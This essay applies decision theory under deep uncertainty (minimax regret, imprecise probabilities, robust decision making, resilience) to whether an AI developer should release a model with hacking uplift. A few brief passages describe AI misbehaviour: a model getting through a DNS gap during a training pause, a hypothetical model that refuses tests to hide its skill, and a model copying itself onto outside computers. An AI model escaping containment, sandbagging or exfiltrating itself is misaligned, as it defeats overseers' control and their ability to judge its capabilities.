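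The value of information helps explain why this pause was easier to justify than a long delay to a release. It ended within a month of the announcement, it stopped the activity that was creating the danger, and its findings could change how training resumed. The summer pause was less encouraging. OpenAI had tested its defences then too, but it learned of the DNS gap only when a model got through it. That model only questioned a chatbot, but one with worse aims would have had the same two and a half hours. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to pause again, so it has reason to decide in advance which findings would start the next pause and which would end it.

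## Choosing when no probability can be trusted

A developer can finish its tests and still not have an estimate it trusts of the probability of high uplift. Experts may disagree about what the results mean, or the deadline may come before there is enough evidence. The developer still has to decide what to do with the model.

It can rule out withholding without using any probabilities, because limited release dominates withholding. For choosing among the remaining options, Dominitz and Manski say that no rule is best, though several are reasonable. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson's remark that situations with a best rule "are rare and uninteresting".

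### Four rules without probabilities

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in a 1950 book, is the rule to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the release example, that option is limited release, which is worth at least 50.

Savage thought maximin too pessimistic. In a 1951 review of Wald's book, he suggested comparing regrets instead. The regret of an option in a state is the gap between its value and the value of the best option in that state:

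regret(*a*, *s*) = max over *b* of *v*(*b*, *s*) − *v*(*a*, *s*).

The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much less an option is worth than the best option in the same scenario. If uplift is low, open release is best, worth 350, so limited release has a regret of 200. If uplift is high, limited release is best, worth 50, so release with safeguards has a regret of 150.

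| Option | Worst outcome | Regret, low uplift | Regret, high uplift | Largest regret | Average value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open release | −1,600 | 0 | 1,650 | 1,650 | −625 |
| Release with safeguards | −100 | 20 | 150 | 150 | 115 |
| Limited release | 50 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Withholding | 0 | 350 | 50 | 350 | 0 |

Minimax regret therefore favours release with safeguards. Giving every state equal weight, a rule often credited to Laplace, also favours it, but only by 115 to 100.

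The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951, which scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. The decision-maker chooses a weight *h* for the best outcome, and the worst gets the remaining weight. Release with safeguards then scores 430*h* − 100 and limited release scores 100*h* + 50, so release with safeguards scores higher than limited release when *h* is above 45%. Open release scores highest only if *h* is above 98.7%.

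These figures are the switching probabilities from the expected-value calculation in another form. Every option has its best outcome when uplift is low, so weighting the best outcome at 45% has the same effect as giving low uplift a 45% probability. A developer that won't state a probability but will state its degree of optimism has therefore, in effect, stated the probability of low uplift.

The rules' recommendations can differ much more than this. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) works through an investor's choice among five company shares in three economic scenarios. One share is dominated. Denœux applies maximin, minimax regret, equal weights, Hurwicz's rule with *h* at one half, and a rule that uses only each share's best outcome. Between them, these rules select all four of the remaining shares.

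Researchers use such rules on real problems. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) combines parts of published climate-economy models into 100 versions, with no agreed probability that any one of them is right. It finds that ranking policies by their largest regret favours faster cuts in emissions.

### What can sway each rule

The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who had to agree on principles of justice without knowing their own place in society would use maximin. Harsanyi (1975) replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* with the case of a New Yorker who is offered a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so a New Yorker who follows maximin must take the dull job, however safe flying is and however much better the Chicago job is.

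Maximin has the same weakness in the release example. Suppose the analyst adds a state in which foreign spies steal the model from a vetted firm, and limited release is worth −1 in that state. The worst outcome of limited release is now below zero, so a developer following maximin would withhold the model. The developer would give up at least 50 in each of the original states to avoid a loss of 1, even if the chance of theft were one in a billion.

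Evidence has little effect on maximin either. Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" and complained that it could require people to act as though they knew nothing, however many experiments they had done. If a test can be wrong, high uplift remains possible after any number of clean results, so the developer would still choose limited release.

Maximin's choice can also change when the analyst counts harm that no option affects. The release table leaves out attacks that would happen without the model. Suppose the harm from these attacks is 1,000 if uplift is low, because criminals already have good tools, and 700 if it is high. Subtracting this harm makes release with safeguards worth −670 if uplift is low and −800 if it is high, and limited release worth −850 and −650, so maximin now favours release with safeguards. The regrets and the gaps between expected values stay the same, because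 the analyst has subtracted the same amount from every option in each column.

Minimax regret has a different weakness, which is that adding an option the developer won't choose can change its choice among the others. Suppose somebody proposes a fifth option, a crash programme to patch the country's computers, which would be worth −500 if uplift is low and 300 if it is high. Its largest regret is 850, so the developer won't choose it. But it raises the best value in the high-uplift state from 50 to 300. The largest regret is now 400 for release with safeguards and 250 for limited release, so the developer switches to limited release.

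The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious objection in 1954. Manski replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that the switch matters only if it makes someone worse off, and that minimax regret never selects a dominated option when it selects only one. His reply shows that the rule is not absurd, but it doesn't help a board that relies on its staff to list the options. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that if an option is best in at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding another suitable option. For example, an employee who wanted open release could add a very ambitious plan worth 2,100 if uplift is low and −2,000 if it is high. The largest regrets would then be 1,750 for open release, 1,770 for safeguards and 1,950 for limited release. A board that uses this rule should agree on the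 list of serious options before anyone calculates regrets.

Equal weights depend on how the analyst divides the states. Denœux splits one of the investor's economic scenarios in two, according to whether there is life on Mars. The payoffs stay the same, but that scenario now gets half the total weight instead of a third, and the investor should buy a different share. In the release example, an analyst might split high uplift into attacks on hospitals and attacks on banks, with the same net values for each. Limited release would then average 83 and release with safeguards 43.

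Hurwicz's rule has an unusual argument in its favour. With Kenneth Arrow, Hurwicz proved that four plausible conditions leave only the best and worst outcomes to consider. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified version:

- Preferences are transitive.
- An option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- It makes no difference which state has which outcome.
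- If two states give the same result as each other under both options, merging them makes no difference to the comparison.

But under a rule of this kind, an option worth 0, 0 and 100 in three states ranks equally with one worth 0, 100 and 100. The second is never worse and is sometimes much better, so anyone should prefer it. The four conditions contradict the requirement to prefer such an option. A commenter on the post reasonably concludes that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weigh the outcomes between the best and the worst.

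### States that are only partly credible

Many of these failures arise because the rules give a far-fetched state as much influence as a realistic one. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) propose giving each state a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, these degrees don't have to add up to 1. The decision-maker multiplies each regret by the state's degree of membership before looking for the largest.

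Suppose the analyst adds a state in which uplift is high and criminals defeat the filters completely. Release with safeguards would then do as much harm as open release, with a value of −1,660 and a regret of 1,710. Under ordinary minimax regret, the developer would switch to limited release, whose largest regret is still 200. If the new state has a membership of 0.05, however, release with safeguards has a weighted regret of only 86 in that state and remains the choice. The developer should switch only if it gives the new state a membership above about 0.12.

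This weighting doesn't work for maximin. If every outcome has a positive value, multiplying one by a small number makes it look worse, so an unlikely state would count for more than a likely one. A state with zero membership would give every option a worst outcome of zero, so all the options would tie.

Dominitz and Manski do not yet know whether real decision-makers can supply these degrees, but they plan to study it. Another objection is that the degrees could be probabilities under another name. This is usually true if the decision-maker uses them to weight values instead of regrets and adds up the results, because dividing the degrees by their sum then turns them into probabilities. The proposal adds most to minimax regret, where a decision-maker could previously only include a state or leave it out.

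### A range of probabilities

Developers usually know something about how likely the states are, even if they can't defend a single figure. An imprecise probability expresses this knowledge as a range or a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that a person who learns something new updates every probability in the set.

Evidence can sometimes supply the range. Manski gives a method in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). Suppose 70% of firms answer a survey, and 20% of those report an attack that used AI. Researchers often assume that the firms that didn't answer resemble those that did, which gives an estimate of 20% for all firms. Without that assumption, the share could be as low as 14%, if none of the firms that didn't answer had such an attack, or as high as 44%, if all of them did. Stronger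 assumptions narrow the range but make it less credible.

No survey covers an unreleased model, so the developer's range would have to come mainly from expert judgement. Suppose the experts will say only that the chance of high uplift is between 5% and 60%.

| Option | Expected value at 5% | Expected value at 60% | Largest expected regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open release | 252.5 | −820 | 910 |
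| Release with safeguards | 308.5 | 72 | 18 |
| Limited release | 145 | 90 | 163.5 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 308.5 |

At every probability in the range, safeguards have a higher expected value than open release, and limited release has a higher expected value than withholding. This rules out open release and withholding. Neither remaining option is better across the whole range, because limited release has a higher expected value than safeguards only when the probability is above 54.5%.

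In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a version of maximin for this situation. The decision-maker finds each option's lowest expected value over the set of probabilities *P*, then chooses the option for which it is highest:

max over *a* of min over *p* in *P* of Σ *p*(*s*) × *v*(*a*, *s*).

This rule favours limited release, by 90 to 72. The decision-maker can instead choose the option whose largest expected regret is smallest. Expected regret is the gap between an option's expected value and the best expected value available at the same probability. The largest expected regret is 18 for safeguards and 163.5 for limited release, so the regret rule favours safeguards.

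Both options have their lowest expected value at 60%, the top of the range, so Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule depends only on the top and favours limited release whenever it is above 54.5%. An adviser who moved the top from 54% to 55% would change the decision, which is awkward for a method meant to avoid relying on exact figures. Expected regret depends on both ends of the range and favours safeguards as long as the midpoint, here 32.5%, is below 54.5%. Dominitz and Manski describe the same midpoint rule for a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively without knowing the chance of illness.

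Expected regret is more useful here because it shows that safeguards can't fall short of the best option by more than 18. But someone could still manipulate the ranking by adding options. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes that Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule doesn't have this problem, since adding or removing an option never changes how it ranks the others.

### Ellsberg's case for caution

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the main argument for judging an option by the least favourable probability in a range. In its example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn at random. Many people would rather win $100 if it is red than if it is black, but they would also rather win $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow.

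No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first suggests that these people think black is less likely than red, but the second suggests the opposite, because yellow wins under either bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule fits both choices. The chance of black could be anything from zero to two-thirds, so in the worst case a bet on black is worth nothing, while a bet on red is worth $33. A bet on black or yellow is worth $67 whatever the chance of black, while a bet on red or yellow could be worth only $33. In each case people choose the bet with known odds, a preference that economists call ambiguity aversion.

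Followers of Savage regard this as a mistake. Yellow pays the same whichever bet a person takes, so it shouldn't affect the choice, and letting it do so breaks the independence condition, much as people's usual choices between Allais's lotteries do. Ellsberg replied that many reasonable people don't want to follow Savage's conditions here, and that their behaviour is "deliberate and orderly". That is a good reason to doubt that ambiguity aversion is mere confusion, but it doesn't establish that a developer acting for society should share it. If the chance of high uplift were in fact 20%, choosing limited release to avoid ambiguity would leave society worse off by 114.

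### When free information is unwelcome

Ranges have a stranger consequence. Suppose the developer is confident that the chance of high uplift is 40%. At that chance, safeguards are worth 158 and limited release is worth 110, so it plans to use safeguards. Someone then offers a free test that records whether the model refuses a set of hacking tasks. One expert says that dangerous models refuse 80% of the time, to hide their skill, and that safe ones refuse 20% of the time. Another expert says the reverse, and the developer has no idea which expert is right.

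If the model refuses, the chance of high uplift is 73% according to the first expert and 14% according to the second. If it doesn't refuse, the first expert's figure is 14% and the second's is 73%. Either way, the developer faces a range of 14% to 73%, and limited release now ranks higher under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, by 77 to 17. The developer can foresee before the test that any result will make it abandon the option it currently prefers. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $48 million to avoid the test, even though the test itself is free.

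Philosophers call this widening of the range dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler describe the objection that dilation can permit, or even require, people to turn down free, relevant information. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, call the conflict puzzling because it seems irrational to pay to avoid free evidence but not to have imprecise beliefs.

The developer could avoid this problem by committing in advance to use safeguards whatever the test shows. That plan is worth 158 whichever expert is right, but it works only if the developer keeps to it once its own decision rule favors something else. A company could make such a commitment by writing down, before a test, how it will respond to each result.

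Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, rejects probability ranges. Suppose someone puts the probability of a claim between 10% and 80% and is offered two bets. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Yet someone who judges each bet separately by its lowest expected value will refuse both, because that value is −$5 for the first and −$7.50 for the second.

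A more permissive rule lets people choose any option that is best at some probability in their range. It allows them to take the bets but doesn't tell them to take either one. It also lets the developer pick safeguards or limited release, but gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The evidence may not support a firmer recommendation. The developer can then decide on other grounds, such as which option would be easier to change later.

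### The precautionary principle

Public debates about uncertain dangers more often appeal to the precautionary principle, a name people use for quite different rules. Under its weak form, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Governments adopted wording of this kind in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under its strong form, nobody may go ahead with an activity that could do serious harm until they have shown it to be safe.

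The weak form is hard to object to. Under it, the developer can't justify publishing openly by arguing that nobody has proved uplift to be high. But it doesn't determine which measures are cost-effective, so the developer still needs another method to choose between safeguards and limited release.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form forbids every course, including inaction. It seems to require withholding the model, but nobody can prove that withholding is safe either. Without a model that finds software flaws, hospitals are left with flaws that criminals may find first. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. The release table makes this mistake easy because it sets withholding at zero, which leaves out the attacks that would happen without the model.

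A defender can answer that some options are more exposed to bad surprises than others. Dominitz and Manski take this idea from the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin and turn it into a calculation. They add a residual state for everything the analyst has not listed and put limits on how much better the safer option would be in that state. At a 20% chance of high uplift, safeguards lead limited release by 114. If the developer gives the residual state a weight of 0.1, on top of 0.8 and 0.2 for the other states, it should switch to limited release only if that option would be at least 1,140 better in the residual state. The calculation can't settle the choice if that advantage could be anywhere from 500 to 5,000.

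This makes precaution a matter of degree and gives both sides something specific to argue about, but it doesn't show how large a surprise to expect.

### When the worst case should decide

Sunstein and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner both accept maximin in special cases. Gardiner adapts three conditions from Rawls: decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they can't accept. He adds that the dangers must be realistic, so that a critic can't block any proposal by inventing a disaster. Sunstein would consider maximin where regulators can't assign probabilities and one course could end in catastrophe, but he is wary of it when avoiding the catastrophe means giving up very large gains or creating other grave dangers.

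The choice between safeguards and limited release doesn't meet these conditions. Limited release guarantees 50, but society would surely care about the chance of getting 330 instead. A loss of $100 million is also far from a catastrophe for a country.

A better candidate is publishing the weights of a model that might help novices make a pandemic virus, when the developer could instead offer the model through its own servers. Most users would lose little if the weights stayed private, and nobody could recall published weights after an outbreak. Researchers who need direct access to the weights would lose more, though the developer could give some of them supervised access. Giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons is a clearer case, since the gain in speed is small compared with the possible loss.

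Harsanyi argued that maximin gives sensible advice only when the option it picks has the highest expected utility, or close to it. The pandemic case supports him. Suppose publishing the weights would add $100 million of benefit and a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. Publishing then fails an expected-value test if it raises the chance of a pandemic by more than one in 100,000. A developer that can't be confident that the increase is smaller than that should keep the weights private under either rule. The conditions are still useful, because people can often agree on them without agreeing on a probability.

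The conditions for using maximin don't settle whether to build superintelligence. Extinction is an unacceptable outcome, estimates of its probability are unreliable, and informed people can't dismiss the possibility. The dispute is over the gains from building superintelligence, which are small under Growiec and Prettner's preferred assumptions and very large in Bostrom's model. Holding back could also have a catastrophic worst case if it moved the work into secret military programmes. People who disagree on these points will disagree about whether maximin applies.

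### Cluelessness about the long run

Every rule so far requires a list of each option's possible outcomes, and the release table covers only one year. In a 2016 paper on what philosophers call cluelessness, Hilary Greaves asks what follows if people care about all the consequences of their actions, including those centuries away.

Some of this ignorance is harmless. A driver who stops to let someone cross the road slightly changes the timing of other people's days, and eventually which children are born. One of those children's descendants might be a tyrant, but the driver has no more reason to expect a tyrant from stopping than from driving on. Greaves thinks it is reasonable to treat such possibilities as cancelling out.

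Long-term effects don't cancel out when there are serious arguments on both sides and no way to weigh them. Greaves discusses charities that save children's lives, which can change the size of the future population. There are reasons to think a larger population would be better and reasons to think it would be worse. Releasing an AI model raises similar questions. It might give defenders years of practice before more dangerous models arrive, or it might push rivals to move faster and take less care. These effects could easily be larger than anything in the table.

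Suppose the long-run effects make release with safeguards anywhere from $10 billion worse to $10 billion better than limited release. The lead of $114 million is then almost no help in choosing between them. Judging a switch by its worst case doesn't help either, because the developer would stay with whichever of the two it had already planned. The permissive rule allows both options.

One response is to count only the effects that people can foresee. That makes a decision possible, but someone who believes that later effects matter would be ignoring most of what they care about. Another is to look for actions whose long-run effects are more clearly good, such as preventing extinction. But people still have to predict whether a particular measure would prevent it, and the developer's release could raise or lower that risk.

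Cluelessness also weakens the argument from dominance, the one step that nearly all decision theorists accept. Over one year, limited release is better than withholding by either 150 or 50. If the later effects of limited release could be bad enough to outweigh that advantage, the developer can no longer rule out withholding.

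## Testing plans against many possible futures

Rules such as minimax regret pick from a fixed list of options. A developer that can't decide between release with safeguards and limited release might do better to find out when each plan would go wrong, then change the plan so that it goes wrong less often. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, a method for doing this with computer simulations. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the usual analysis backward, because it starts from a plan instead of a prediction.

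1. The people involved in the decision list the uncertainties, the options, the relationships that link options to results, and the measures of success. The relationships usually take the form of a computer model.
2. Analysts run a plan through the model under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions. Each set is one future.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the futures in which the plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
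4. They revise the plan to deal with those conditions, and run it again.
5. They compare the plans that remain, including how hard each would be to carry out, and the decision-makers choose.

In 2005, a water agency in Southern California wrote a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan against 200 futures and counted it as failing if costs were at least 20% above the original estimate. It failed in about 120. Three conditions together explained most of the failures: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less rain reaching the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. If any one of these was missing, the plan did reasonably well. RAND then added a rule that the agency would compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. That rule alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version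 that also added more recycling and water storage, which failed in 25.

### How it differs from forecasting and worst-case planning

A forecaster would have asked how much rain to expect. People who disagree about that can argue for years or agree on a figure that turns out to be wrong. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that, under deep uncertainty, predictions can also undermine trust in the experts who make them.

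A dispute about terrorism insurance shows how a single forecast can hide an important assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers. Two government bodies estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied that payment from 0% to 100% of the losses, along with 16 other quantities. Only two of the 17 made much difference, the payment and the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses. At almost any payment above zero, the guarantee saved taxpayers money. Congress renewed it. The claim that the analysis influenced the debate comes from RAND itself, but the mistake RAND found in the earlier estimates is easy to check.

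Worst-case planning also avoids forecasts, but one disastrous future out of 200 is enough to rule out a plan that does well in the other 199. In robust decision making, the analyst examines what makes that future different and whether a cheap change to the plan would deal with it.

### Stress-testing the safeguards

The sensitivity analysis of the release example singled out the safeguards' effectiveness as the figure most open to doubt. The original table has them preventing 78% of the harm when uplift is high. Suppose instead that they prevent an unknown share *e*, and that everything else in the table stays the same. If *p* is the chance of high uplift, the lead of release with safeguards over limited release, in millions of dollars, is

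180 + 110*p* − 2,000*p*(1 − *e*).

If the chance of high uplift is 20%, safeguards are ahead when they prevent more than about 50% of the harm. If the chance is 40%, they have to prevent more than 72% to be ahead. The table gives the lead in 25 futures.

| Chance of high uplift | 10% prevented | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 11 | 51 | 91 | 131 | 171 |
| 20% | −158 | −78 | 2 | 82 | 162 |
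| 30% | −327 | −207 | −87 | 33 | 153 |
| 40% | −496 | −336 | −176 | −16 | 144 |
| 50% | −665 | −465 | −265 | −65 | 135 |

Release with safeguards falls behind in 13 of the 25 futures, where a higher chance of high uplift coincides with weaker filters. If the chance of high uplift is only 10%, the plan stays slightly ahead even with filters that stop a tenth of the harm. It also stays ahead when the chance is high if the filters stop 90%. An analyst could summarize the conditions for failure as a chance of high uplift of at least 20% and filters that stop at most 70% of the harm. This summary covers all 13 failures and three futures in which release with safeguards still comes out ahead, but a more exact description would be harder to remember and use. With thousands of futures and dozens of uncertainties, analysts use statistical software to find such conditions.

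### An adaptive plan

An adaptive plan specifies what to do now, what to measure, and what to do when the measurement crosses a set level, called a trigger. Here the developer could begin with limited release, spend three months measuring how well the safeguards work, and release the model to the public with safeguards if they prevent more than 72% of the harm. Otherwise it would continue with limited release.

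If the measurement is accurate, only the futures in the last column pass the trigger.

| Plan | Futures in which it does worse than limited release | Largest shortfall from the better of the two original options ($m) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Release with safeguards at once | 13 | 665 |
| Limited release all year | 0 | 171 |
| Limited release, then safeguards if they pass 72% | 0 | 131 |

Under the original assumptions of a 20% chance of high uplift and 78% of the harm prevented, the adaptive plan is worth about $28 million less than releasing with safeguards at once, because the public waits three months. That difference is modest compared with the hundreds of millions the plan protects against losing.

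The trigger uses the higher figure, 72%, because the developer doesn't know whether the chance of high uplift is 20% or 40%. With a trigger of 50%, the developer would widen access too early if the chance was 40% and the safeguards prevented, say, 60% of the harm. But 72% is still too low if the chance is 50%, because the safeguards would then need to prevent 76.5% of the harm.

Measuring the share of attacks that the filters stop is harder than choosing the trigger. Vetted customers won't attack the filters much, so the developer would have to hire people to try. If the filters stop 160 of 200 attempts, the true rate is probably between 74% and 85%, which is above the trigger. If they stop 40 of 50, the range is 67% to 89%, which is too wide to show whether they meet it. Even filters that stop most attempts may not prevent most of the harm, because a single successful attack could do most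 of the damage.

The plan should also include a trigger for returning to limited release, such as somebody publishing a prompt that defeats the filters. The developer can make that change the same day if the model runs only on the developer's servers. Publishing the weights is irreversible, so it can only be the last step of an adaptive plan.

### One hundred climate models

The July 2026 study *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* applied these ideas to climate policy on a much larger scale. Its 100 model structures combined five projections of population, economic growth and emissions, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the damage from warming. For each structure, the researchers calculated the emissions path that would be best if that structure were true. They then tested each of the 100 policies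 in all 100 structures and ranked the policies by their largest regret. They used probabilities only for the uncertain numbers within each structure.

The winning policy reaches zero emissions in 2050. About 80% of the candidates take longer. A separate policy, which the researchers calculated by treating every structure as equally likely, takes nearly 30 years longer. Under the winning policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C and never exceeds 2.6°C in any structure, whereas across all 10,000 combinations it reaches as much as 5°C. (Each of these temperatures is itself an average over the uncertain numbers within a structure.)

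Fast cuts do best because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much causes roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting too little by the same amount, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as large. The worst cases come from model structures in which warming permanently slows economic growth instead of reducing output one year at a time. Economists still disagree about whether warming slows growth permanently. The researchers also had to limit that damage estimate by hand, because over several centuries it gave cold countries such as Mongolia and Finland gains of thousands of times their normal GDP.

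The study reports that ranking policies by average regret instead of largest regret also selects a policy that reaches zero in 2050, and treats this as a sign that the result doesn't depend on the worst case. That check is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had left the policy with the lowest average regret out of the 100 candidates. A policy's average regret is the average of the best achievable welfare, which is the same for every policy, minus the policy's own average welfare. The lowest average regret therefore belongs to the policy with the highest average welfare, which is the slower, equal-weights policy. The case for 2050 depends on giving special attention to the largest regrets. That can be reasonable for the climate, but it makes the case partly a choice about values.

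The study also varies the costs of cutting emissions less than it varies the damages. Both cost versions come from the same model and differ only in whether removing more carbon than the world emits becomes possible after 2050 or after 2100. If fast cuts turned out far more expensive than that model allows, the regrets could be less lopsided. The policies also never change as people learn, so the study leaves out the adapting that helped the water agency most.

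### What exists for AI

Researchers have proposed testing AI plans against many possible futures far more often than they have done it. The main exception is *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study that simulated 81 packages of automation policy over thousands of futures. It separates "vertical" automation, which improves work that machines already do, from "horizontal" automation, which gives machines work that people do now. All the best-performing packages strongly encouraged vertical automation, whatever the policy's objective. The study applies robust decision making to AI, but it measures success by growth and inequality, so it can't help a developer decide whether to publish a model that finds software flaws.

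RAND has studied AI crises by running exercises with people instead of simulating plans. Girven reports 52 two-hour sessions, based on nine scenarios, in which officials, researchers and executives respond to a crisis involving artificial general intelligence. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four sessions of one scenario, a robot insurgency, with players acting as senior US national security officials. Such exercises can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but because each session follows only one future, they can't show in what share of futures a policy fails.

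Other groups write a few futures by hand. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, builds five scenarios from six critical uncertainties so that officials can test policies against them. Even if each uncertainty had only two values, there would be 64 combinations. Five scenarios are easier to discuss in a meeting, but a policy could pass all five and fail in most of the rest. Partnership on AI's *planning for more than one future* asked participants at a workshop on jobs to vote on which measures would hold up in either of two futures. The votes record which measures participants found promising but don't test whether those measures would work.

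Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have proposed applying the full method to AI governance. One proposal is to simulate governments, companies and users as agents that each follow their own rules. Another is to set up a consultancy that would test think tanks' plans against tens of thousands of futures. Neither proposal reports any simulation results.

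Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies cover what a company will do when its own model crosses a capability threshold, but say little about what everyone else should do once prevention has failed. If a model copied itself onto outside computers but couldn't improve itself further, the developer, the cloud companies and the government might each wait for one of the others to act. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which they would all file "if-then" plans for a shared set of scenarios, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The plans would be checked for gaps and conflicts, and companies could forfeit a bond if they failed to act when their trigger was met.

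The registry is also only a proposal, and Mengesha runs no simulation to test it. Similar arrangements exist for disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents, which is some reason to think it could work. Mengesha admits that companies might file impressive plans they do not intend to carry out.

### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, is another way to look for robust plans without probabilities. The analyst starts from a best guess and a minimum acceptable result, then asks how wrong the guess could be before an option falls below that minimum. If *ũ* is the guess and *r* the minimum, the robustness of option *a* is

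α(*a*) = the largest α such that *v*(*a*, *u*) ≥ *r* for every *u* within α of *ũ*.

In the release example, suppose the developer guesses a 20% chance of high uplift and requires an expected value of at least $100 million. Release with safeguards meets this requirement until the chance reaches 53%, and limited release until it reaches 50%. Release with safeguards is therefore slightly more robust, because the guess can be too low by 33 percentage points rather than 30. If the developer requires only $80 million, these margins grow to 38 points for release with safeguards and 50 for limited release, so limited release is more robust. The developer doesn't have to state how likely the errors are, but its choice depends on the expected value it requires.

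The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory searches only near the initial guess. Suppose one plan fails only when the chance of high uplift is between 25% and 30%, because it relies on emergency government money that arrives once the chance passes 30%. A second plan fails whenever the chance is above 35%. If the initial guess is 20%, info-gap theory gives the first plan a robustness of 5 percentage points and the second 15, although the second fails over a far wider range.

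Defenders correctly answer that the search has no outer limit, but it stops at the first failure, so nothing beyond that point affects the ranking. The ranking makes sense if the truth is probably close to the guess, but an analyst who believes that has made a judgement about probability after all. Under deep uncertainty, the guess may be the least reliable part of the analysis. Testing plans across the whole range, as in robust decision making, avoids this particular problem.

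### Resilience as a policy

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) look for a policy that people can support even if they disagree about where AI is heading. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, while others expect uncontrollable superintelligence much sooner. Defending against one of these futures can make the other worse. For example, restricting powerful models to a few companies might keep them from criminals, but it would also concentrate power and create single points of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject such restrictions and put resilience at the centre of policy, meaning steps taken now that help society cope with whatever happens. These include stronger defences, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

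In the release example, suppose a programme of hospital backups and faster patching costs $60 million a year and reduces the losses from all the relevant attacks by 10%. If the developer withholds the model, those attacks cost $800 million a year and the programme saves $80 million. If the developer publishes the model and uplift is high, the programme saves $280 million. The savings exceed the programme's cost in both cases, so an optimist and a pessimist about AI can both support it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also argues for making resilience a core part of national AI strategy, on grounds of competitiveness.

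Resilience works only when recovery is possible, though, as when a hospital restores its records from a backup. Deaths in a pandemic can't be reversed, and after extinction nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Mengesha, who wants far more spending on resilience, grants that prevention still has the higher expected value for existential risk. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, add that the case for intervening can weaken as evidence accumulates. For example, closing borders helps most early in an epidemic, when officials know least, and does little once the disease is widespread.

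Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that restrictions also fail in some futures, such as one in which the few permitted developers lose control. This is a good argument against relying on restrictions alone. But it doesn't make resilience robust, because resilience fails in every future with an irreversible catastrophe, and only someone who thinks those futures very unlikely can accept that weakness. The hospital backups are worth buying either way, but buying them doesn't settle whether to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a virus.

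### Imagined futures and missed triggers

A simulation can only test the futures that somebody thought to include. The 25 futures in the release example vary two numbers, and limited release looks safe in all of them. None includes the theft of the model from a vetted firm, and running 25,000 futures that vary the same two numbers wouldn't reveal that danger either. Inviting critics to add futures helps, as long as the analysts can turn the critics' fears into something a model can calculate.

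Choosing the range also brings back the probability judgements that the method was supposed to avoid. Release with safeguards does at least as well as limited release in 12 of the 25 futures, or 48%. If the analyst had stopped at a 30% chance of high uplift, the figure would have been 10 of 15, or 67%, with the same model and safeguards. Counting futures gives equal weight to every future included and no weight to those left out. Sytsma's study defines robustness as the probability of achieving the desired outcome across its scenarios, but this is a probability only if the scenarios are a fair sample of what could happen. Reporting the conditions under which a plan fails is safer than reporting the percentage, because readers can then judge how likely those conditions are.

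Another weakness of adaptive plans is that someone has to notice the trigger and act on it. Kolt and colleagues found that major AI rules, including the EU's AI Act, provide for revision but don't specify what information should lead to it. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, since nobody can write a rule for every contingency, but it lets officials decide each time that revision isn't needed yet. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, and that monitoring without steady funding becomes occasional check-ins.

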